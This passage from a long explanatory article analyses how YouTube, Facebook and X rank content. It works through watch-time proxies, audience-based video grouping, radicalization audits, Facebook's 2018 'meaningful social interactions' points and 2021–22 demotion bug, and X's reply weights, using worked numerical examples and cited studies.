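| Bread-making lesson | 20 | 5 | 0.100 | 100/980 = 0.102 |

Ranking by the odds instead of by clicks moves the bread lesson ahead of the misleading thumbnail. The odds are always higher than the true watch time. The error is only 2 per cent for the bread lesson, but for a video that half of all people click on, the odds are double the true watch time.

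Watch time is still a proxy for interest, since somebody who falls asleep with a video playing leaves the same record as somebody who is fascinated by it. YouTube's current advice to creators lists other signals, including likes, dislikes, "not interested" marks and satisfaction surveys.

### A cooking video with the wrong first audience

A video's vector depends on who watches it, so an unusual first audience can place it among the wrong videos. Whether the mistake lasts depends on whom the system shows the video to next.

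Suppose a channel that plays rain sounds and slow piano music links to a new cooking video. The video's first 25 viewers are 5 cooking fans, whose vectors are (1, 0), and 20 fans of relaxation videos, at (0, 1). As a shortcut for the training steps described earlier, let the video's vector be the average of its viewers' vectors:

(5 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0, 1)) / 25 = (0.2, 0.8)

The video now scores 0.8 for a relaxation fan and 0.2 for a cooking fan, so the system offers it mainly to relaxation fans. If they make up 95 of the next 100 viewers, the vector moves to (0.08, 0.92). The mistake also becomes harder to undo. After the first 25 viewers, another 15 cooking fans would have brought the video to (0.5, 0.5), but after 125 viewers it would take 105.

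The cooking fans' greater enthusiasm can correct the error, but only if the system shows them the video often enough. Say half of the cooking fans shown the video watch it, compared with a fifth of the relaxation fans. If the system shares out displays in proportion to the scores, cooking fans get 20 per cent of the displays but make up 38 per cent of the new viewers, and the video moves back towards cooking. If they get only 5 per cent of the displays, they make up 12 per cent of the new viewers and the error grows. Ranked lists tend to produce the second result because people look mostly at the top items.

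The misplaced video also affects other recommendations. When a cooking fan watches it, the system places that viewer slightly closer to relaxation videos and may start recommending more of them. YouTube uses many more signals than this simplified example, including some that could reveal that the video is about cooking. But relaxation fans may enjoy the video, so their behaviour gives the system little reason to look for a better audience.

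### Ordinary family videos in 2019

LAist's *Down The Rabbit Hole* recounts a June 2019 *New York Times* report that YouTube could recommend videos of young children to people who had been watching sexual content. Many were ordinary family videos. According to The Star's *YouTube bans kids from livestreaming video unless accompanied by an adult* (2019), YouTube said that the vast majority of videos featuring minors broke no rules and were "innocently posted".

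Grouping videos by shared viewers would explain this, although YouTube did not confirm it as the cause. If some people watch both kinds of video, their viewing histories link the two, even though the videos have nothing else in common. Predicting more accurately who would watch would not have helped, because those viewers were the wrong audience.

YouTube responded by limiting recommendations of videos that showed minors in risky situations, even when the videos followed its rules. The change affected tens of millions of videos, according to YouTube's *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019). The company also improved its classifier for identifying videos that may put minors at risk. The limits were thus based on a judgement about the video itself, which overrode the prediction of who would watch it. Innocent uploaders lost some reach as a result, which seems a reasonable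 trade-off for protecting minors.

### Do recommendations lead people to extreme videos?

Grouping by audience also raised the worry that someone who watches a few partisan videos might be grouped with more committed partisans and start to receive whatever they watch. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce "borderline" content, and it later claimed that watch time from recommendations of such content had fallen by 50 per cent. The main audits were done after this change, and nobody outside the company can now rerun the earlier system.

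*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 30 seconds of 100 different videos from one of five political groups, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers recorded each sock puppet's homepage, then had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

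The homepages clearly reflected the training. The first recommendation was also very right for 65.5 per cent of the very-right puppets, and very left for 58 per cent of the very-left ones. Further along the trail, the videos became only slightly more extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets watching very-right videos, and moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets watching very-left videos. The published paper calls these shifts small. An earlier version, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported somewhat larger shifts and described the recommendations as "increasingly radical".

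The drift towards conspiracy, extremist and other "problematic" channels was clearer. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36.1 per cent of the puppets encountered at least one video from these channels. The last figure is so much higher than the others mostly because each trail had many steps. A 2 per cent chance at each of 20 independent steps gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one such video.

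Haroon and colleagues also trained a few dozen puppets, each on a single news channel. Only 23 of the 184 homepage recommendations for the MSNBC puppets came from MSNBC, and 21 of the 176 for the Fox News puppets came from Fox, but the top recommendation nearly always matched the channel's politics. The recommendations therefore reflected the channel's political leaning more than the channel itself. This is consistent with YouTube grouping videos by audience, though similar topics or titles could produce the same pattern.

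The researchers also relied on audiences to measure each video's politics. They looked at the Twitter users who had shared a video and scored it by counting the prominent partisans on each side whom those users followed. A left-wing clip that right-wing users shared to mock it could therefore score as right-wing. Haroon and colleagues checked their scores against human judgements, but individual videos could still be scored wrongly in this way.

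A bot that takes every recommendation can't reveal how often people do the same. For Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded both the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The study ran from July to December 2020. It used lists by researchers and other experts to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The researchers then counted "rabbit hole" events, adding one condition at a time:

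| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

A small, willing audience did most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels. 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels, and about half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube. But when someone watched a video from an alternative channel, 47.9 per cent of the recommendations beside it were also for alternative channel videos.

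The strict definition leaves out anyone who already subscribed to the channels, and recommendations may have introduced some of those people to them before the study began. The category of alternative channels is also broad. Joe Rogan's podcast accounted for more than a fifth of the time spent on these channels, and many of his listeners would not see the podcast as a step towards extremism.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, drew 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos the person had watched. Then the first bot watched the person's next 60 videos, the second always took the top sidebar recommendation, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and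 the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

On average, all three bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers, but it grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each additional far-right video in the first 60. At 0.003 per video, twenty more far-right videos would widen it by 0.06, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08.

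In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's history. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the homepage adjusted more slowly, but the sidebar adjusted just as quickly. The sidebar therefore seems to depend mostly on recent viewing.

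These results contradict those of Haroon and colleagues less than they appear to. A viewer's next videos might average 0.15 on some partisan scale, while a bot with the same history that follows recommendations averages 0.10. The recommendations would then be more partisan than a neutral feed at 0 but more moderate than the viewer's own choices. Haroon's audit mainly measures the gap between recommendations and a neutral feed, and Hosseinmardi's mainly measures the gap between recommendations and the viewer's choices.

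Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, showed that one system could produce both findings. They simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five political topics, with recommendations based on what the ten most similar users had watched. Far-right videos made up 12.5 per cent of the catalogue. When users who began with a far-right video picked at random from their recommendations, the far-right share rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. When users chose according to taste, they never watched more extreme content than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue. The model represents politics only through who likes what, so "extreme" here means niche, and the same thing could happen with other niche subjects, such as Japanese carpentry. This is a possible explanation, but the simulation used only one set of parameters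 and kept users' tastes fixed.

Hosseinmardi's design also treats people's taste as fixed. The bots copied the histories of people who had already been using YouTube's recommendations, so the experiment compares following recommendations blindly with choosing freely, rather than YouTube with and without a recommender. If years of recommendations had made someone more partisan, the method would count that as the person's own preference. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, argue that a full test must also measure whether the videos change what people think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports a limited effect in the short term.

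*Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concluded that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". The bot results support this, but the records of real viewers suggest that few people take such a path. There is little evidence that YouTube has commonly drawn ordinary viewers into extremism since 2019. It remains an open question whether it did so in earlier years, when journalists first made the claim.

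### AI videos and reposted clips in 2026

A copied clip attracts much the same viewers as the original, so a system that groups videos by audience will place the two together. YouTube also can't tell from viewing records whether a person or an AI program made a video, so it has to judge copying and AI use by other means. Some of its measures are enforcement decisions, which punish a channel under a written rule, while others only change how the recommender ranks videos.

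In January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers, according to Constantin's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (2026). "AI slop" is a common name for low-quality, mass-produced AI content. In July the company clarified which videos can cost a channel its advertising income. These include repetitive videos, "off-putting" ones and those with fake AI experts, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Both are enforcement measures, but creators may still use AI tools if they add something original, according to a statement by YouTube staff relayed by Search Engine Land.

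YouTube has also been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. Viewers know whether they liked a video, but they often can't tell how it was made. A human narrator speaking over stock footage may sound like a machine. Tubefilter puts uploads at more than 20 million a day, so even a system that wrongly flagged one video in a thousand would make about 20,000 mistakes a day.

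Constantin reports that "faceless" creators, who never appear on camera, believe YouTube is already penalising their human-made work. These are the creators' own accounts, not measurements. A false AI label could reduce their reach, but so could ordinary learned ranking if viewers spend longer on videos with a visible host. YouTube could check the survey by including videos whose origin it knows and counting how often viewers misjudge that origin. It could test the ranking by showing randomly chosen viewers otherwise identical videos with and without a host.

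On 1 October 2026 YouTube announced a change to how it ranks Shorts, its short vertical videos. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, reported that channels that mainly repost other people's clips without significant changes will "likely see less distribution". Commentary, distinctive editing or new storytelling counts as significant, but small technical edits do not. Southern (2026), in *YouTube To Cut Reach Of Channels Reposting Barely Changed Clips*, also describes this as a change to recommendations, so it is separate from the strikes, lost income and terminations that YouTube can impose under its spam policy. YouTube says the change is consistent with that policy.

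The judgement applies to the whole channel, so one wrong label could reduce the reach of every Short on it. A channel that mostly reposts could also lose reach for its original work. YouTube gave no start date and did not say what share of reposts is too many or how a channel can recover. Rijo contrasts this with Instagram, which looks at an account's last 30 days of posts and lets its owner check whether they are eligible for recommendation. YouTube announced no such check, so a creator whose Shorts suddenly lose views cannot easily tell whether the channel was wrongly labelled or viewers lost interest.

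## Facebook: the 2018 ranking change and the 2021–22 ranking failure

Leaked documents help explain two shifts in which posts got views on Facebook. The first followed Facebook's decision in January 2018 to change how it ranked posts in the feed. The second began in October 2021, when a fault stopped the feed from demoting posts that Facebook had decided to demote.

Most of what outsiders know about the 2018 change comes from more than 1,300 internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Gizmodo has since published many of them, and *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists them by topic. They include research reports, proposals and staff conversations, so a document may express one employee's opinion rather than a company finding. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's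 integrity staff warns that outsiders easily misread them.

### A points system for interactions

In 2017, Facebook users were liking, commenting and resharing less, and writing fewer posts of their own. Facebook's staff feared that users might eventually leave, and they never fully worked out the cause of the decline, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal company documents.

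On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve well-being, because research suggested that contact with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The documents show that Facebook also had a less public aim, to reverse the decline in engagement.

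The new metric gave each interaction a number of points. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, gives the values that an internal note of December 2017 set for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

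A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same values except for event invitations, where they list 5 points for a reply and 30 for an RSVP.

Under these rules, a five-word comment from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points whether it was insulting or sympathetic. Facebook measured its success by these points and arranged the feed to maximize them.

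The team had little more than a month to settle the values. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. The team also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. The scale therefore partly reflected how well an interaction encouraged someone to post again, which doesn't show whether readers were glad to see the post. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

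### The angry reaction

Facebook gave every reaction emoji the same five points, so an angry face counted as much as a heart and five times as much as a like. Before the launch, one employee asked whether the feed would fill with controversial posts, since a post about buying coffee gets a few likes while a political fight gets angry faces. Colleagues replied that this was possible and that the company was working to avoid promoting bait.

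In November 2019 an internal study found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts than on other political and health posts. The objection to the weight doesn't depend on this correlation, because someone who clicks the angry face may want to see less of such content, and the feed used the click as a signal to show more. Zuckerberg had once suggested the angry face to a user who wanted a dislike button. The meaning of an emoji also varied by country. Another internal note reported that people in Myanmar saw a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

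By December 2019 an emoji counted four times as much as a like. Early in 2020 Facebook decided to lower the weight of all the emojis together. "Angry" was worth 1.5 points when an internal post of 15 September announced that it would fall to zero around 1 October. "Love" and "care" would get 2 points and the remaining emojis 1. The choice of weight depended partly on how it would look in public. According to the July proposal for this change, Facebook discussed with its communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

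With a weight of zero, angry reactions no longer raised a post's ranking, but they didn't lower it either. An angry comment could still count in the post's favour, and replies on X have the same problem.

### What the feed's own researchers found

According to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz, the change was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including comments and likes between users, the number of daily users, and revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to the note, users spent more time looking at the feed. These may be different measures.

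The benefits varied by country and did not all last. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a mixture of MSI and more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Users were less pleased than the metrics suggested. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users, so favouring friends seems to have done what Facebook promised. Researchers blamed the decline on the heavy weight given to comments and reshares. They wrote that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

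They paid particular attention to a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in one person's feed if the model predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Suppose, in an invented example, that a reader has a 0.10 probability of liking a post and a 0.02 probability of resharing it, and that each reshare would collect another 40 points from other people. The post's score is then

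0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.00

Four fifths of the first post's score comes from what other people might do. Without this downstream term, the score falls from 1.00 to 0.20. A family photograph with a 0.30 probability of a like and no chance of a reshare scores 0.30 either way, so it ranks below the first post only when the term is included.

Early tests indicated that weakening this term reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for political ("civic") and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

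Limiting the change to politics and health meant that a classifier first had to recognise such posts. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the disclosed notes, acknowledges that the civic classifier missed a lot in many countries at risk of violence. The note announces a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Three per cent of users would be split into three groups, each receiving one change, and another 1 per cent would serve as a control group. The first change would slow posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, the second would rank posts lower if they were at least two reshares from the original, and the third would remove the downstream term for all content. None of the changes requires a judgement about a particular post, so they still apply to posts the classifier misses, but they also slow harmless popular posts.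 The note says that the three changes have "proven effects" on misinformation but gives no figures, and it was written before the test produced results.

Facebook disputed the broader conclusions people drew from the documents. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account, and that the company had tested three versions before launch. Andy Stone, another spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, noting that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but the researchers had made a narrower claim about which posts the feed rewarded. The company later partly conceded this claim. In August 2021 it announced wider tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that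 for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post. "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching anyone. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

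Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter. According to the data firm Comscore, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, while traffic fell by 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at Topix, a local news site. These are falls in total traffic, so Facebook may not account for all of them. But Facebook's analysis that November supported part of his complaint. Links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and the same pattern appeared across 13 other popular publishers and sites. An upsetting story could attract both clicks and angry comments, so the analysis does not prove that the comments caused the clicks, but either way a publisher deciding what to write next would see that posts with more negative comments got more clicks.

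Political parties described similar pressure. Facebook researchers wrote in an internal report of April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and they heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

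These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have reason to blame Facebook for unpleasant campaigns. Outside measurements don't settle the question. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain much of that. The Engadget article *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States, where shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones. Engagement did not rise in the same way on Twitter, which makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, but the researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

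If the parties' accounts are right, the loop can change the training data even if readers respond to each kind of post exactly as before. For example, a hypothetical party might publish five negative and five positive posts a week. If the feed gives each negative post 2,000 views and each positive one 1,000, negative posts get 10,000 of the 15,000 views, or 67 per cent. The party notices and switches to eight negative posts and two positive ones, much as the Polish party said it had. Negative posts then get 16,000 of 18,000 views, or 89 per cent. The next model trains on a log with many more examples of negative posts and fewer of positive ones.

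The change in supply also affects audits. If every post had received the same number of views, negative posts would have had 50 per cent of the views at first and 80 per cent later. The ranking gave them 67 per cent and then 89 per cent, so it amplified them by a factor of about 1.3 at first and 1.1 later. An auditor who arrived late would find the ranking more neutral than an earlier auditor would have, even though readers were now seeing more negative posts. Switching to a chronological feed at that point would also help less, because most of the available posts would already be negative.

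Clementson (2026) builds a general argument on this in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in November 2026. The article describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, shows people what spreads and so gradually changes which messages are available to everyone. On this view, a ranked feed could do serious harm even if a few months of it changed nobody's opinions. That would help reconcile the concern about feeds with the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which changed people's feeds for three months without measurably changing several political attitudes.

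The argument is plausible, but the journal published it as a commentary, and the experiments it opens with compared readers, not publishers. They do not rule out an effect on what publishers produce, but they provide no evidence of one. The same is true of a later experiment on more than 15,000 users, reported in AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), in which cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent had no measurable effect on beliefs. An experiment can change individual users' feeds while publishers go on writing for everybody else.

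A later finding suggests that publishers don't respond to every change in reward. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined over five million posts by 40 news organisations. Reactions to news fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, when Facebook was deliberately giving news less prominence, while reactions to a set of non-news pages rose. The study found that a smaller supply of news could not explain the fall. News organisations seem to have kept posting despite a much smaller reward, perhaps because they were producing the articles anyway. This doesn't show whether they changed the tone of their posts, which is what matters for Clementson's argument. A direct test would compare what the same publishers posted on Facebook and on another platform before and after January 2018.

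### The failure of the demotions

Facebook ranks posts partly by engagement, but it also "demotes" some, lowering their position without deleting them. These include posts that come close to breaking the rules, posts that its classifiers rate as likely to break them and posts from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation. Facebook does this because, as Zuckerberg explained in 2018, people engage with a post more as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. An employee wrote in a note quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* that "ranking-by-engagement runs the risk of favoring the problematic".

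Demotion therefore has to counteract the engagement model. In the earlier example of two posts, a political provocation scored 0.200 and a holiday photograph 0.130. If the provocation came from a repeat spreader of misinformation, and demotion halved its score, it would drop to 0.100 and rank below the photograph. (I invented the halving because Facebook had not disclosed how strongly its demotions worked.) If the demotion then failed, the provocation would return to 0.200 and rank above the photograph again. The demoted posts with the highest predicted engagement gain the most from such a failure.

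*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (The Verge, 2022) revealed from an internal report that Facebook's demotions had failed. The public evidence consists of journalists' accounts of that report and statements by Meta, Facebook's parent company. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was spreading posts from repeat offenders, which outside fact-checkers had reviewed, instead of suppressing them. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

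The Verge describes the failure as lasting six months, although the dates it gives are closer to five. According to internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect before October 2021. Neither The Verge nor Meta explained what set it off. The bug also affected demotions of probable nudity, violence and, shortly before the fix, Russian state media, which Facebook had just promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine. Facebook could still delete posts that clearly broke its rules.

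Facebook had already identified the repeat offenders' accounts, but its feed ranking did not use that information, so better fact-checking or a more accurate classifier would not have helped. Facebook discovered the fault through its effect on views, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long while the effect was small.

The Verge wrote that views rose by as much as 30 per cent worldwide, and later clarified that this referred to accounts Facebook had designated as repeat misinformation offenders. The 30 per cent figure was the peak over five months. According to the internal report, up to half of all feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks", which does not mean that half of the posts people saw were harmful.

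Meta described a much smaller problem. Its spokesman Joe Osborne confirmed a software bug and "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) quotes him as saying that the bug affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts are never eligible for demotion. He added that other demotions and fact-checking labels had stayed in place.

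The Verge's report and Meta's statement could both be accurate. If repeat offenders normally received 1 million of every billion views, a 30 per cent rise would give them 1.3 million. The extra 300,000 views would be a large gain for those accounts but only 0.03 per cent of all views. Neither source gives the real starting figure, which is needed to calculate how much misinformation the bug added.

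The owner of one of those accounts would have seen a sudden, unexplained rise in views, then an equally unexplained fall. The bug may also have affected ranking after it was fixed, because the extra views could produce clicks and comments. Unless Facebook removed those weeks from its training data, later models would have learned from those clicks and comments as ordinary signs of interest.

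## X: a feed that treats angry replies as interest

Facebook could distinguish an angry emoji from a heart, and it eventually cut the angry emoji's weight to zero. Replies are harder to sort. X has given them a high weight for years, and "thank you" and "you should be ashamed" each count as one reply.

### The arithmetic of a reply

Twitter, which became X later that year, first published its weights in March 2023. In that version a reply was worth 27 retweets, as CSMaP reported, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. An update soon halved the weight of a plain reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. These numbers are now history, but they make the problem easy to see. Here are two invented posts:

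| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Points from likes | Points from replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.077 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.410 |

A viewer is ten times as likely to like post A as post B, but B's score is more than five times as high. The calculation is the same whether B is a request for book recommendations that draws friendly replies or an insult to the viewer's home town that draws hostile ones.

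With a like weighted at 0.5, B ranks above A whenever a reply weighs more than about 1.6, so Twitter would have had to cut the reply weight by nearly 90 per cent to put A first.

The formula gave users some protection against unwanted posts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that it gave a large weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". Users could therefore improve their feeds by marking what they disliked. But someone who argues with a post instead of dismissing it adds only a reply to the log. Narayanan also approved that the formula seemed to leave out involuntary signals, such as pausing over a post, because people pause over trash they would never share. X has since given pauses a small weight.

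### What readers thought of the ranked posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside audit of the feed, conducted a few weeks before Twitter published its weights. The researchers preregistered the audit, meaning that they filed their outcomes and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Some took part more than once, making 1,730 sessions in total. In each session, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the person's ranked feed and the first ten from a chronological feed. The participant then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet.

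This design compares each person's ranked feed with the same person's chronological one, so differences between people can't explain the results. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
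| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Political tweets were often angry even in the chronological feed, where 52 per cent expressed anger, but ranking raised the share to 62 per cent. It also raised the share expressing hostility to the other side from 38 to 46 per cent.

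The last two rows are the most relevant to misclassification. Participants said they liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than those a list of the newest posts would have shown.

In the audit, tweets from political opponents made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11 per cent in the chronological one, while the share from the reader's own side was almost the same in both. The audit found no sign that the ranking limited people to tweets from their own side, but people thought worse of their opponents after seeing more of their tweets.

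Milli and her co-authors measured only the first ten tweets in each feed, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than American adults overall. The chronological feed may also have contained tweets that people wrote with the algorithm in mind, in which case the comparison understates the algorithm's influence. Because the audit tested the ranking as a whole, it can't show how much of the extra anger came from the weight on replies.

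### Replies that clash with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later examined replies separately in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They studied 715 active X users in the United States during September and October 2024, matching the group to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains only accounts they followed.

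Participants also filled in a questionnaire on 19 values, including humility, hedonism, tolerance and dominance, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The researchers rated the posts in both feeds on the same values and compared the ratings with each person's answers (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect the person's values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they clashed with those values than if they matched them.

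Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, interviewed Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, about the cause. Likes and reposts mostly went to content people valued. The mismatch between engagement and what people valued appeared in replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions.

Replies can supply much of a post's score even when they are a small share of its interactions. Suppose that 68 of 1,000 interactions are replies and the rest are likes. At the 2023 weights, the replies are worth 68 × 13.5 = 918 points and the likes 932 × 0.5 = 466, so replies supply two thirds of the total. If the rest are reposts instead, replies supply about half. Nobody outside X knows which weights it was using in autumn 2024, so this example only illustrates how a rare action could dominate the score.

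Stanford HAI's summary goes further than this evidence by stating that disagreeable posts draw more engagement than agreeable ones. Engagement clashed with people's values in replies, which were a small minority of interactions, so most engagement in the study probably did reflect those values.

The pattern was stronger among Democrats, who replied more to posts that clashed with their values and saw more of them. Epstein told Gault that he did not know why. X may carry more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more likely to reply to posts they disagree with.

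The study is observational, so it could not establish that replies caused the mismatch. Some of the mismatch could arise without outrage, because people follow accounts that share their values, and mixing in strangers' posts will usually make a feed match those values less well. For example, suppose 60 per cent of posts from followed accounts express a value the person holds, against 40 per cent of posts in general. A feed that draws half its posts at random from each source will express that value in 50 per cent of its posts. A cleaner test would set the reply weight to zero for a random group of users, which only X can do. The study also measured values, not whether the feed changes political opinions, though an experiment summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) suggests it may.

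### The reply from X

The best support for Epstein's explanation came from Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product. In a response reported in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026), Bier wrote that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people to get a reaction. He added that X now boosted this prediction 15-fold for posts by friends. He gave no figures for the effect, but he could have seen internal data that Epstein and colleagues could not.

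X had published its new weights a few days earlier. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists them in full. A like still weighs 0.5 and a repost 1. A reply weighs 5, with 15 added if the viewer and the author follow each other. The total of 20 is four times the weight of an ordinary reply, so Bier's "15-fold" probably refers to the 15 added points.

X has therefore not stopped favouring replies. With the August weights, post A scores 0.060 and post B 0.155. If A comes from a friend, the bonus lifts its score to 0.090. If B comes from a stranger, X multiplies its score by 0.75, which leaves 0.116, so B still comes first. A overtakes B only if the probability of a reply to A rises from 0.002 to more than 0.0033. The bonus raises the scores of friends' posts a lot when they are likely to start a conversation, whether a chat or a quarrel, and only a little when people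 enjoy them without replying.

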